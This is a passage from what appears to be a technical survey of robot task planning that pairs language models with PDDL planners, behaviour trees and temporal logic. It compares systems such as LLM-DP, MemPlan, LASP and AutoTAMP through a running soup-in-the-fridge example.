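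2. It picks a likely place for each unseen object. It does this three times, which gives three complete problem files.
3. A planner solves each file, and the system takes its next action from the shortest plan.
4. The robot observes the result. If the soup isn't in the place it is looking at, the system removes that place from the list. New information leads to new guesses and new plans.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, LLM-DP completed 96% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a household benchmark based on ALFRED in which the agent has to find the objects first. ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between short reasoning and single actions, completed 54% with the same model.

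Dagan and colleagues then replaced the model's guesses with random ones, and the success rate stayed at 96%. Successful tasks took 15.0 actions on average instead of 13.2, while the number of tokens fell from 633,000 to 67,000. The model's general knowledge therefore saved the robot some actions but did not affect whether it succeeded, because after a wrong guess the robot opens the cupboard, finds no soup and rules that cupboard out.

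A wrong guess does more harm when it makes the goal appear already met. For example, if the model guesses that the soup is already in the fridge, the planner returns an empty plan. If all three guesses have this problem, LLM-DP guesses again, but only once.

Choosing the shortest plan also favours whichever guess puts the soup closest, even if another guess is more likely. The system also assumes perfect observation, so if the soup were hidden behind the milk, a real robot using this method would wrongly rule out the shelf holding it.

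### Guesses written as facts

LLM-DP limits the damage from a bad guess by making several guesses and checking them quickly. A simpler system could write one guess into the problem file and plan all the way to the goal. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared this "aggressive" approach with a "conservative" one that uses only observed facts and plans towards subgoals, much as PDDLEGO does.

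The experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek Flash and Qwen3.8-27B on a nine-room version of Coin Collector. In some tests, the aggressive methods were given statistics about the layouts, for example that one room was west of another 83% of the time. An ordinary PDDL file can't express that probability, so the model has to leave the connection out or state it as certain. If a route depends on four independent guesses that are each right 83% of the time, all four will be right only 47% of the time.

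At least 30% of the connections in the aggressive method's problem files were ones the agent had never observed. The models relied most on the statistics with high percentages and treated them almost as facts.

Both approaches solved similar shares of the problems. With the statistics, the aggressive approach needed about 40% fewer calls to the model. Without them, it saved few calls and caused far more failed moves. The statistics were accurate because they came from the test problems themselves, and Huang and colleagues did not test inaccurate ones.

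They also tried starting aggressively and switching to the conservative approach after a set number of failures. When the model wrote plans directly, this reduced failed attempts and needed almost as few calls as guessing throughout. They recommend guessing when a mistake is easy to undo and relying on observed facts when it isn't. For example, opening the wrong cupboard wastes a few seconds, but a robot should not pour milk into something based on a guess.

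Older planning methods can handle unknown facts. A conformant planner looks for one sequence of actions that works in every possible case. A contingent planner returns a plan with branches, such as opening the fridge and, if the shelf is full, using the cupboard instead. Huang and colleagues note that such planners need a complete, hand-written model.

### Guesses as costs

A guess can also affect the order of the search without becoming a fact. In Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *MemPlan*, the domain file stays fixed and a program rebuilds the problem file after every action. If the robot hasn't found the soup, the file contains a placeholder for it, along with an action for checking each place where it might be. Each check has a cost:

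cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − score)

The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the place is related to the task, based on a comparison of their text descriptions. If the kitchen cupboard scores 0.6 and a bathroom cabinet 0.2, the action costs of checking them are 1 and 4, respectively. The planner will tend to choose the cupboard, but it can still send the robot to the bathroom. Once a check fails, later problem files exclude that place.

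Song and Hoehndorf removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, running seven text games three times each. With equal costs for all places, the agent still got a perfect score but needed 38 steps instead of 31. Without the record of failed checks, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.64 and the agent repeated 12 checks per run. Without placeholders, the score fell to 0.27 because the planner could not refer to an object the agent hadn't found.

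The record of failed checks can also cause failures. If the system misreads an observation and concludes that the soup isn't in the cupboard, it excludes the right place from every later plan. Song and Hoehndorf suggest lowering a doubtful place's priority instead of excluding it.

They also compared methods on 134 ALFWorld tasks. The LLM-DP row repeats its 2023 result with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Method | Success | Average actions | Tokens |
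|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 10.9 | 2.74 million |
| PDDLego+, the successor to PDDLEGO | 94.8% | 14.3 | 2.31 million |
| LLM-DP | 96.0% | 13.2 | 0.63 million |
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.9 | 0.91 million |

MemPlan and GPT-5.1 differ by two tasks out of 134 on the text version of ALFWorld. That benchmark is now too easy to show whether a planner improves success, but it is still useful for comparing how many actions and tokens methods need. Robotouille, a set of simulated cooking tasks, is harder. MemPlan completed 41% of its tasks with delayed action effects, and GPT-5.1 with ReAct completed 25%.

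### Searching backwards from the goal

The methods so far complete the initial state, by exploring or guessing, so that a planner can search forwards from it. A planner can also start from the goal and work out what would have to be true, as STRIPS did. This is called regression. For each action that could achieve part of the goal, the planner removes what the action achieves and adds what it requires. Here is the soup problem in reverse, with `has-room` as a precondition of `put`:

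| Action, from last to first | What must be true before it |
|---|---|
| `(close-door fridge)` | `(at soup fridge)`, `(hand-empty)` |
| `(put soup fridge)` | `(holding soup)`, `(is-open fridge)`, `(has-room fridge)` |
| `(pick soup ?p)` | `(hand-empty)`, `(at soup ?p)`, `(is-open ?p)`, `(is-open fridge)`, `(has-room fridge)` |
| `(open-door fridge)` | `(hand-empty)`, `(at soup ?p)`, `(is-open ?p)`, `(has-room fridge)` |

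The variable `?p` never had to be bound to a particular place, and unknown facts are treated as things to check rather than as false. The last row therefore lists what the robot has to find out: which open place the soup is in, and whether the fridge has room.

*Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) combines regression with predicates written in ordinary language. Because the plan keeps its variables, planning time and memory do not depend on the number of objects. In a building with 1,000 items and 50 places, a planner that fills in all the variables first has to handle 50,000 concrete versions of `pick`, while regression uses one template. The robot still has to search the building for an object that fits.

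Plain-language predicates also help when the goal and the actions use different words. If someone asks the robot to heat the bread and its only relevant action is toasting, a PDDL planner finds no plan, because `heated` and `toasted` are unrelated symbols. NL-PDDL uses commonsense entailment, a judgement about whether one statement follows from another, to recognise that toasted bread is also heated. The reverse doesn't hold, since bread warmed in a microwave is heated but not toasted.

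NL-PDDL substantially outperformed existing methods in Blocksworld and in the text and visual versions of ALFWorld, and it handled long tasks and complex goals better. However, its plans are only as reliable as its matches between phrases. If it misses a match, the robot fails to find a plan that exists. A false match is worse. For example, if the system decided that soup taken out of the fridge counts as heated soup, the planner would return a plan that satisfies the formal goal but leaves the soup cold.

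Several of the same researchers had earlier built LLM-Regress, introduced in *Open-World Planning via Lifted Regression with LLM-Inferred Affordances for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025). It searches backwards with ordinary predicates and asks a language model about affordances, meaning what an object can be used for, only when a plan depends on one. For example, it might ask which of the objects in view can clean a plate. The table shows how much wrong guesses matter by comparing success rates with different sources for this knowledge. The second benchmark adds more varied uses of objects, and the third involves placing things on a table.

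| Source of affordances | ALFWorld | ALFWorld-Afford | Tabletop-Afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (any object can do anything) | 12% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 81% | 83% |
| The correct answers | 100% | 98% | 100% |

LLM-Regress almost never failed with correct affordances, so nearly all its failures came from the language model's guesses about them. Some of those guesses were reasonable but didn't match the simulator's rules, such as using a plate to cool bread. When an action fails, LLM-Regress withdraws the guess behind it and records the failure. With three attempts at each ALFWorld-Afford task, its success rate rose from 81% to 91%.

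Asking the model for less information also prevented errors. Only 35% of ALFWorld tasks succeeded when GPT-4o had to supply the affordances for a whole task in advance so that Fast Downward could search forwards.

### Events that the domain never named

If the PDDL files cannot express that a fridge is broken, neither exploration nor backward search will lead the robot to use a cool box instead. *Robot Task Planning and Situation Handling in Open Worlds* (2022) addresses such "situations", which it defines as unforeseen states of the world that may stop a normally reliable solution from working. Its system, COWP, combines a hand-written PDDL planner with GPT-3. When a situation arises, COWP checks whether the current plan is still likely to work. If not, it asks the language model for relevant common-sense knowledge, adds the answers to the preconditions and effects of the robot's actions,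 and plans again. It can also report that there is no solution.

In the kitchen, this would work only if the goal allowed a substitute. The goal `(at soup fridge)` rules out a cool box, whatever the language model suggests. A more flexible goal would be:

```
(:goal (exists (?c - container)
         (and (at soup ?c) (keeps-cold ?c)
              (not (is-open ?c)))))
```

When the fridge breaks, the system would remove `(keeps-cold fridge)`, declare the cool box as a container and add `(keeps-cold cool-box)`. The planner would then find the same four steps with the cool box in place of the fridge.

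The later version of COWP, *Integrating Action Knowledge and LLMs for Task Planning and Situation Handling* (2023), attributes the soundness of its plans to the action knowledge that human experts wrote. But a plan is sound only relative to the PDDL files, which here include whatever the language model adds. If the model suggested that an insulated but unchilled lunch bag keeps a can of soup cold, the resulting plan would be valid and every action would succeed, but the mistake would go unnoticed until someone felt the can.

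COWP has to receive a description of what has gone wrong. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning*, start from a failed action instead. In their example, a robot has to heat milk from a bottle that isn't safe in a microwave. The domain file lacks the rule that liquid must go into a container, so the planner has the robot pour the milk onto a sandwich, and it runs over the table. Their system, LASP, then repairs the files:

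1. A language model receives the task, the actions so far and a description of the mess, and lists possible causes.
2. For the first cause, it writes a new precondition, plus a new property if the domain can't yet express it. Here the property might be "can hold liquid".
3. The planner tries again. If it finds no plan, the model picks a suitable object from the surroundings, such as a mug, and adds it to the files.
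4. The robot carries out the new plan. If a different error occurs, LASP starts again from the partly repaired files. If the same error occurs, it discards the repair and tries the next cause.

A wrong diagnosis therefore doesn't stay in the files if the error returns. But the robot has to repeat the action to discover the mistake, and could spill more milk. A wrong rule can also stay in the files if the plan happens to work. Suppose the model decided that milk must go into something white, and the only white object was a mug. The plan would work, but the rule would later stop the robot from using a blue mug.

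LASP can add missing preconditions, properties and objects, but not missing effects. It also works only when something visibly goes wrong. It would not detect the broken fridge, because the robot can put the soup inside and shut the door as usual.

### Exploring first, then planning

Systems that alternate between looking and planning have to decide after each observation whether they know enough. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) separates looking from planning. In the first phase, a vision-language model chooses where to go and which containers to open, and proposes facts from each image. A control program records an object's location only if the robot has located it from several viewpoints or successfully interacted with it, such as by briefly picking it up. The model's general knowledge affects where the robot looks, but its guesses don't enter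 the initial state without this evidence.

In the second phase, a language model writes the plan, and a PDDL domain restricts what it can write. Before each token, a program works out which actions are possible in the current symbolic state and blocks any token that doesn't continue one of them. At the start of the soup problem, the model could write `(open-door fridge)`, `(close-door fridge)` or `(pick soup counter)`, but not `(put soup fridge)`.

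This doesn't stop the model from picking up the soup first, which is possible but wasteful. The system therefore adds Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, scores them with the kind of heuristics that classical planners use, and spends more time on the promising ones.

The researchers tested the system on 200 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, and on the 134 ALFWorld tasks, this time with camera images instead of text. The table shows what each part of the second phase contributed with Qwen3.5-27B.

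| How the model wrote the plan | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| With only possible actions allowed | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| With search | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| With both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The system needed both parts on ALFWorld, probably because successful plans there were longer, with up to 30 actions compared with at most eight in VirtualHome. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, reached 94.5% and 90.3% with the full system. Gemini 3 Flash, choosing each action directly from the current image, reached 91.0% and 50.8%. This direct approach lacked some of the full system's help, including the PDDL domain and the program that tracked where the robot had looked. The goals came from the benchmarks' symbolic annotations, so the test did not include translating instructions into goals.

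Nearly all the remaining failures began in the first phase. The robot missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place in about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, whereas only 1.0% of ALFWorld tasks failed after it had gathered the right facts. Small objects, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, were a typical problem. The second phase produces one complete plan without taking any more images, so it can't recover an object the first phase missed. Returning to exploration whenever planning failed, as PDDLEGO does, would give the robot another chance to find missed objects.

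## Learning new predicates and actions from experience

After the milk ran over the table, LASP added a property such as "can hold liquid" to a kitchen domain that people had already written, for which they had chosen predicates such as `holding`, `hand-empty` and `is-open`. A language model can propose such predicates from a written description, but the description contains only what its author thought to mention. Predicates can also come from a robot's own attempts at a task, because these show which differences between situations affect what it can do.

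### Symbols that follow from skills

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, argue that a robot's skills determine which symbols it needs for planning. They define a symbol as the name of a set of physical situations, together with a test for whether the robot is in one of them. For example, "the fridge is open" names every arrangement of the kitchen in which the door is open far enough, wherever the other objects are.

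Suppose the robot may currently be in any situation in a set Z₀. It can count on the first skill only if all of Z₀ lies inside I₁, the set of situations in which that skill can start. Running the skill leads to a new set of possible situations, Z₁, which has to lie inside I₂, and so on. A plan of *n* skills is certain to run if and only if

Z₀ ⊆ I₁, Z₁ ⊆ I₂, …, Zₙ₋₁ ⊆ Iₙ

To check any plan, a robot needs symbols for the states where each skill can start and rules for working out where the skill leads. It needs nothing else, because the check uses no other sets of states. Goals can be handled the same way by treating each one as a final skill that can start only when the goal holds.

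In the kitchen, the third skill is `put`. The domain file describes its starting situations with two facts, `(holding soup)` and `(is-open fridge)`. The real I₃ is smaller, because the skill also needs a gap on the shelf big enough for the can and the gripper. If the robot hasn't looked inside the fridge, Z₂ includes situations with a packed shelf, so Z₂ does not lie inside I₃ and the plan fails the test. The robot needs a new fact, `(has-room fridge)`, to represent the missing condition. Putting a jar on the shelf may make this fact false, and taking one out may make it true.

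A symbol derived in this way depends on the robot, since a slimmer gripper would fit into smaller gaps. For the fridge door, the method would give both `wide-open` and `shut`, because `put` and the goal depend on different door positions. It would give no symbol for the can's colour, because no skill depends on it. No skill depends on whether the fridge is cold either, so `keeps-cold` would appear only if a goal required it.

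Konidaris and colleagues had a program learn such symbols from the depth measurements, map locations and joint angles of a real wheeled robot with an arm. One symbol was true when a cupboard door was open, which determined whether the robot could pick up the bottle inside.

The method has two main limits. First, it produces short descriptions only for skills with consistent results, such as a grasp that ends with the can in the gripper wherever the can stood. A skill like "walk through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms, so the program would have to split it into one skill per door. Second, the symbols have no variables, so a symbol for this can and this shelf does not help with a jar in the cupboard. *Learning Portable Representations* calls this lack of generality a major shortcoming.

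### Keeping the predicates that make planning work

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, learn predicates with variables, which carry over to new objects. People supply the skills, measurements of each object such as its position, the predicates needed to state goals, and 50 to 200 demonstrations. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates 200 candidate predicates, starting with the simplest. Each compares a measurement with a threshold or builds on a known predicate, using "not" and "for all".
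2. It adds one candidate at a time to the goal predicates. For each set it tries, it learns the actions by grouping demonstrated steps that changed the same facts. The facts that were true before every step in a group become the preconditions.
3. It scores the set by estimating how long a planner would take with those actions, keeps the best addition, and repeats until no candidate helps.
4. It trains a sampler for each action.

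The score relies on the demonstrations being close to the shortest possible. If the planner finds a shorter plan than the demonstrator used, something is probably wrong with it. The program estimates the chance that a symbolic plan will work as

(1 − ε) × ε^|difference in length|, with ε = 0.00001

Suppose the kitchen started with only the predicates `at` and `is-open`. The planner would open the fridge, put the soup in and close the door, without picking the soup up. This plan has three steps and the demonstration has four, so its estimated chance of working is about 1 in 100,000. Adding `holding` restores the missing step. But a plan that picks up the soup before opening the fridge also has four steps, so comparing lengths would not show that the hand must be empty. The score also depends on how many states the planner searches, so `hand-empty` could still improve it by ruling out useless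 moves.

In a block-stacking task, the program added three predicates in turn. At first, the planner produced plans in which the robot stacked blocks it had never picked up. Adding a predicate equivalent to "holding" fixed this, but the planner then had the robot take a block from under another one. Adding "nothing above" fixed that, but the planner then had the robot hold two blocks at once until the program added "hand empty".

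The table shows success on 50 new tasks per domain. These tasks have more objects and harder goals than the demonstrations, and planning is limited to ten seconds.

| Simulated task | Goal predicates only | With invented predicates | With hand-written predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing blocks along a line | 39.6% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Stacking blocks | 3.2% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Washing, painting and storing objects | 0% | 100% | 99.6% |
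| Fastening parts with tools | 0% | 96.8% | 100% |

Silver and colleagues also tried a common approach from earlier work, choosing predicates by how well the resulting actions predicted the next symbolic state. This picked good predicates but too few. In block stacking, actions built from "holding" and the goal predicates already predicted every demonstrated change, so adding "hand empty" would not have improved the predictions.

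Optimising for planning can also add to the actions the kind of advice that PDDL's designers left out. In the line task, the program invented a predicate for "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking up a block. The gripper can lift a block from a target, but the demonstrator never had a reason to. In a task where a block started on the wrong target, the learned action would rule out the move that the robot needed.

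### Proposing predicates by name

Silver and colleagues' candidate predicates could use only the measurements that people had provided. Pretrained vision-language models removed that restriction because they can suggest a predicate, such as "the jug is in the coffee machine", and then judge whether it is true in an image.

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) represents each predicate as a short Python program that can query a vision-language model about an image. The program for "holding" first checks whether the gripper is open. If it is, the program returns false; otherwise it crops the image to the gripper and the block and queries the model. Some predicates are derived from others, such as whether a block is on a plate, either directly or on top of other blocks.

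The robot in this study learns without demonstrations, by trying plans on 5 to 20 training tasks. The model proposes predicates from situations in which a skill worked or failed, or from images taken before and after a skill runs. A program then keeps a small set of predicates that separates the successes from the failures. In a coffee-making task, learning began with 800 failed plans and ended after eight rounds with none. The final set had 9 of the 46 proposed predicates.

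Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated domains, with 50 larger tasks in each of five runs. For example, a robot that had learned to fill one cup had to fill two or three. The system solved nearly all the tasks and did about as well as with hand-written predicates.

They also had to change how the robot learned preconditions. When there is only one cup, the jug is always both full and in the machine just before the robot pours. Silver and colleagues' method keeps both facts as preconditions, so with three cups the robot would return the jug to the machine before every pour. The new method looks for the fewest conditions that explain the successes and failures, and keeps only "the jug is full".

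*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) went back to demonstrations but needed far fewer. A person wearing a camera recorded 6 demonstrations of clearing and wiping a table, and 10 of using a juicer. A vision-language model proposed facts about the images, and a program turned these into predicates with variables. The model then judged whether each candidate held in each image, and a version of Silver and colleagues' search chose which to keep.

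The four-legged robot Spot then faced new situations in other rooms. The table compares how often the system produced a correct plan with how often Gemini 2.0 Flash did when planning directly with the demonstrations in its prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash also judged the predicates.

| Test, with three starting situations each | Cleanup, learned predicates | Cleanup, model alone | Juice, learned predicates | Juice, model alone |
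|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New surroundings | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| More objects | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New goal, first | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New goal, second | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | 15 | 11 | 10 | 5 |

Most of the advantage came from new goals, which required the robot to combine steps from separate demonstrations. One such goal was to tip an eraser out of a bin, wipe the table and put the eraser back. Three trials per cell are too few to compare individual tests, but the totals differ in the same direction for both tasks. People had supplied the skills and a clear description of every relevant object.

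The candidates had to be narrowed down, because in most domains the model proposed more than 100 predicates, and learning actions from all of them failed completely. Letting the model choose the predicates itself worked worse than the search, because it kept redundant pairs such as "raw" and "cooked".

### A domain from one demonstration

Kamale and Berenson (2026), in *PDDL-ART*, reduced the input to a task description, the names of the available actions and objects, and a single demonstration with images and the positions of the gripper and objects. A vision-language model writes the PDDL domain and problem files, and the system corrects them in two stages. It first checks them with a parser and the Fast Downward planner, and compares them with the demonstration's first image and the task description. The robot then carries out the plan in simulation, and the model checks whether each action's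 preconditions and effects match the corresponding part of the demonstration. For facts that a picture doesn't show, the model can measure distances or look up what was true earlier.

In some of the tasks, the final state is almost the same as the initial state. To change the oil, the robot unscrews a cap, pours in oil and screws the cap back on. If the goal requires only a fastened cap, the initial state already satisfies it and the planner returns an empty plan. The model therefore has to invent a predicate such as `IsOpenedOnce`, which becomes true when the robot removes the cap and stays true. This works like the `violated` flag for the fridge door, except that the goal requires the predicate to be true.

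The table compares the system with GPT-5.5 planning directly after step-by-step reasoning. PDDL-ART also used GPT-5.5, and each task had ten trials.

| Task | Steps in a short plan | Model alone | PDDL-ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the oil level | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Open and close the oil cap | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Change the oil filter | 9 | 30% | 80% |
| Change the oil | 11 | 60% | 90% |
| Fetch cooking items, 5 objects | 17 | 100% | 100% |
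| Fetch cooking items, 12 objects | 37 | 80% | 90% |
| Average | | 78.3% | 93.3% |

The filter and oil changes account for most of the gap. PDDL-ART averaged 55% without any corrections and 76.7% with only the first stage, which is slightly below the model alone. The gain over the model alone therefore came from the second stage, which uses the robot's own run.

The system was tested on the tasks it had seen demonstrated, so the 93.3% measures how well it reproduced a known task. Liang and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues provide better evidence about new tasks. Kamale and Berenson note that each domain contains only what one demonstration required. A kitchen domain learned from a demonstration of putting soup in the fridge might have no action for taking it out.

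### Merging thousands of small domains

One way to get a broader domain is to combine many small ones. *UniDomain* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) started from 12,393 recorded demonstrations of real robots handling objects. For each demonstration, a program picked out key video frames and a vision-language model wrote a small domain file. A language model then revised the file, wrote test problems for a planner, and checked whether a resulting plan made sense.

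Together, the files contained 3,137 actions and 2,875 predicates. Planners could not use this collection directly, partly because files used different names for the same thing. For example, `holding` in one file might be `gripping` in another.

For a given kind of task, the system selects relevant files and merges them in pairs, repeating this with the results until one domain remains. It compares names by how similar their wording is, then asks a language model whether the closest matches mean the same thing. Merging 40 files this way produced a domain with 78 predicates and 61 actions.

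With GPT-4.1 writing the problem files, the merged domain solved 85% of 100 new tasks involving blocks, desks and kitchens. Using only the most relevant small domain for each task solved 19%. When a language model merged all the files at once, the result had syntax errors and no planner could use it. People judged the plans with help from a language model and operated the robots by remote control, so the 85% measures only planning.

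Merging can also make actions too strict, because a merged action keeps the preconditions of both originals. If the system combined picking up from a counter with picking up from a fridge, the merged action might require the counter to be open, as the hand-written `pick` does.

### Predicates without a meaning for people

A learned predicate may predict well and still mean nothing to a person. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver et al., 2025) is a clear example. It trains a separate neural network for each predicate to judge whether that predicate is true. The program guesses which actions make an unknown predicate true and which make it false, and this guess determines what the network should output before and after each demonstrated action.

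A bad guess about which actions change a predicate can give the same situation contradictory labels. Suppose the program guesses that looking at an object and grasping it both change the predicate from false to true, and the robot always looks just before it grasps. The predicate would then have to be true after looking but false before grasping, even though these are the same situation. The network can't learn both labels, and the program uses the network's errors to choose its next guess.

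The system needed 500 demonstrations in each of four simulated domains and 2,000 in each of the other two. On tasks with more objects, it succeeded 77% of the time on average. In block stacking it solved 82% of such tasks, compared with 63% when the researchers supplied the effects of human-designed predicates and the networks learned only to recognise those predicates. On a real Spot robot, it succeeded 78% and 55% of the time on two tasks, close to the 83% and 59% of a planner that an expert built by hand.

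The predicates have names like `P1_1` and `P2_1`, and Li and colleagues interpret them through the actions that use them. Picking up a platform requires `P1_1`, and grasping the target object makes it false, so the robot has to arrange the platforms first. `P1_1` might mean "the hand is empty", but the network could be responding to something else that always accompanied an empty hand in the demonstrations.

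Suppose a network learned to judge whether a kitchen robot can put soup in the fridge, and the fridge light was on in every successful demonstration. The network might respond to the light. Its predictions would then be good until the bulb failed, and the owner couldn't work out the cause from a domain file that called the learned predicate only `P7`.

A name such as `has-room` makes this kind of fault easier to find, because the owner can look at the shelf and see that the robot is wrong. It lets a language model connect the predicate to a request such as "make room for the cake". The name also lets a pretrained model use its earlier training, which is probably a large part of why Athalye and colleagues needed only 6 to 10 demonstrations.

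A model can propose a useful predicate but be unable to judge when it holds. In one of Liang and colleagues' tasks, some blocks were too heavy to lift. The model proposed the sensible predicates `IsWood` and `IsMetal`, but it couldn't tell the materials apart in the simulated images. The researchers tried black and white blocks, which didn't help, and finally used red and green ones. The model also couldn't judge reliably whether a jug was full, so they supplied that predicate themselves. On Athalye and colleagues' real robot, every failure came from a misjudged predicate. Selection removes many unreliable predicates, but it can't help when the task depends on one that the model judges badly.

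A predicate can have a clear name and still be the wrong precondition for an action, as "the jug is in the machine" is for pouring. A clear name also doesn't settle exactly when the predicate is true. A vision-language model may judge that a shelf has room because there is a visible gap, although the gripper can't reach it. Konidaris and colleagues' definition avoids this mismatch by starting from what the skill can do, but it doesn't name the resulting predicates.

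Silver, Liang, Athalye, Li and their colleagues all gave their systems the skills and the predicates for stating goals. Such a system can invent `has-room` as a step towards `(at soup fridge)`, but it couldn't express a request for cold soup as a goal until someone added a predicate for temperature.

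## Temporal logic, behaviour trees and program code in place of PDDL

An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, so new predicates help less when a request also concerns how the robot should carry out the task. Language models can also write notations that describe the whole run or control the robot directly.

### One instruction in four notations

Suppose a robot is told to "put the soup away, and never leave the fridge open while you do something else", and it also has to put a dirty cup from the counter in the sink. The translator first has to decide what "something else" covers. It can't include fetching the soup, because the robot has only one gripper and must open the fridge before it picks up the can. A workable reading is that the robot must not move the cup while the fridge is open.

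With an ordinary goal, four plans tie for the shortest, at six actions each. The robot can move the cup before opening the fridge, right after opening it, after putting the soup in, or after shutting the door. Two of these plans break the rule, and a planner has no reason to avoid them. PDDL3.0 can rule them out:

```
(:goal (and (at soup fridge) (at cup sink)
            (not (is-open fridge))))
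(:constraints
  (always (imply (is-open fridge) (not (holding cup)))))
```

With Fast Downward, someone would have to use the `violated` flag again, this time set by `pick`.

Temporal logic is a family of logics with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so one formula can describe a whole run. Signal temporal logic adds times. F with the interval [0,180] means "at some moment in the next 180 seconds", and G means "throughout". The instruction becomes:

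```
G[0,180] (fridge open → not holding cup)
and F[0,180] (soup in fridge and cup in sink and fridge closed)
```

Adding `G[0,150] (fridge open → F[0,30] fridge closed)` would forbid leaving the door open for more than 30 seconds at a time.

A behaviour tree is a control program that the robot runs repeatedly from the top. A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds.

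```
Sequence
  Fallback
    Is the soup in the fridge?
    Sequence
      Fallback: is the fridge open? / open it
      Fallback: holding the soup? / pick it up
      Put the soup in the fridge
  Fallback: is the fridge closed? / close it
  Fallback: is the cup in the sink? / move it there
```

The robot follows the fridge rule because the branch that closes the fridge comes before the branch that moves the cup, although the tree does not state the rule. If somebody reopens the fridge before the robot picks up the cup, the robot shuts it on the next pass. But if somebody shuts the fridge while the robot is holding the soup, the robot will try to open it with a full gripper. Whoever writes the tree has to foresee this and add a branch for putting the soup down.

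In Python, six function calls in the right order would carry out the task. A second function could test the rule on a record of the run:

```python
def rule_holds(history):
    return not any(s.is_open("fridge") and s.holding("cup")
                   for s in history)
```

| Notation | Where the fridge rule appears | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| PDDL | In a constraint or a flag | A parser, a planner and a validator that support the feature |
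| Temporal logic | In one formula | A syntax checker, a planner for such formulas, or a program that tests a recorded run |
| Behaviour tree | In the order of the branches | Trial runs, or a program that compares the tree with a temporal-logic formula |
| Python | In the order of the calls, or in a test function | Trial runs |

*Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) cites a framework for the comparison in the third row. Other notations include the action language BC+, which *DecoVer* uses for household tasks.

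### Formulas about a whole run

*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 and GPT-4 to translate instructions into signal temporal logic for robots moving around two-dimensional maps. A planner then jointly chose the order in which to visit places and a timed path between them.

The system corrects the formula in two ways. A simple program checks the syntax and returns any errors to the model, up to five times. After the planner finds a path, the model receives a timed list of the places the robot would visit and judges, without a reference formula, whether the list fits the instruction. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the formula, for up to three rounds. For the fridge rule, the model would see in the list that the robot picked up the cup before the door closed, which is probably easier to spot than a mistake in the formula.

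The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4 completed with one robot. In the second column, GPT-4 chose the steps itself and received feedback about any it could not carry out.

| Task | Own steps | Formula, uncorrected | Formula, syntax corrected | Both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a house | 92.0% | 43.5% | 59.5% | 82.5% |
| The same, with a strict time limit | 49.0% | 42.0% | 59.0% | 82.0% |
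| Collecting keys for locked doors | 0.0% | 42.7% | 70.0% | 87.7% |

Without a time limit, the robot could go directly between any two places in the house, so writing a formula only added a chance of error. The formulas helped when the route and the timing affected each other. In three multi-robot tasks, GPT-4 had success rates of 79% to 100% with both corrections and 0% to 47% when it chose the steps itself.

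These results cover only navigation. The formulas could require a robot to enter a region or stay out of it, and the planner needed the shape and position of every obstacle. Chen and colleagues note that their planner does not immediately apply to handling objects, so it could not have planned for the soup formula.

### Trees that react during the run

*EmboTeam* (Zeng, Wang and Li, 2026) uses behaviour trees to coordinate teams of robots. For example, if one robot puts the soup away while another takes the cup to the sink, the second has to wait until the fridge is shut. For each step, a language model fills in seven fields: the robot, the preconditions, the skill, the expected effects, the events to wait for, the events to announce, and what to do if a precondition fails.

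PDDL comes in before the robots move. A planner uses a fixed domain file, which the model can't change, to check that the effects of each step are reachable. The system then looks for conflicts between steps, such as two robots needing the same object. The robots never run the planner's plans. Instead, the system turns each step into a small tree:

1. Wait for the listed events.
2. Check the preconditions, and replan locally if one fails.
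3. Run the skill.
4. Check the effects.
5. Announce that the step is finished.

In the kitchen, the second robot would wait for the event "fridge closed", which the first robot announces only after checking the door. If the event doesn't come within a set time, the whole team stops.

Zeng and colleagues tested the system on 42 simulated household tasks for two to four robots. With GPT-4o, it completed 55%, compared with 12% for LaMMA-P, an earlier system that also pairs a language model with a PDDL planner. The success rate was 71% on the 21 tasks in which the robots could work independently and 38% on the 21 in which one robot had to wait for another.

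Without the PDDL stage, the two rates fell to 43% and 19%. Without the waiting and announcing, success on the dependent tasks fell from 38% (eight tasks) to 10% (two tasks). Without the trees, the two rates were 14% and 10%, but this version matches LaMMA-P on all eight reported scores. Its row may simply repeat LaMMA-P's results, which weakens the evidence that the trees themselves made the difference.

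### Python functions in place of a domain file

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, keep PDDL's preconditions and effects but have a language model write them in Python. In simplified form, the kitchen's `put` would become:

```python
def put_precondition(state, item, place):
    return state.holding(item) and state.is_open(place)

def put_effect(state, item, place):
    state.remove("holding", item)
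    state.add("at", item, place)
    return state
```

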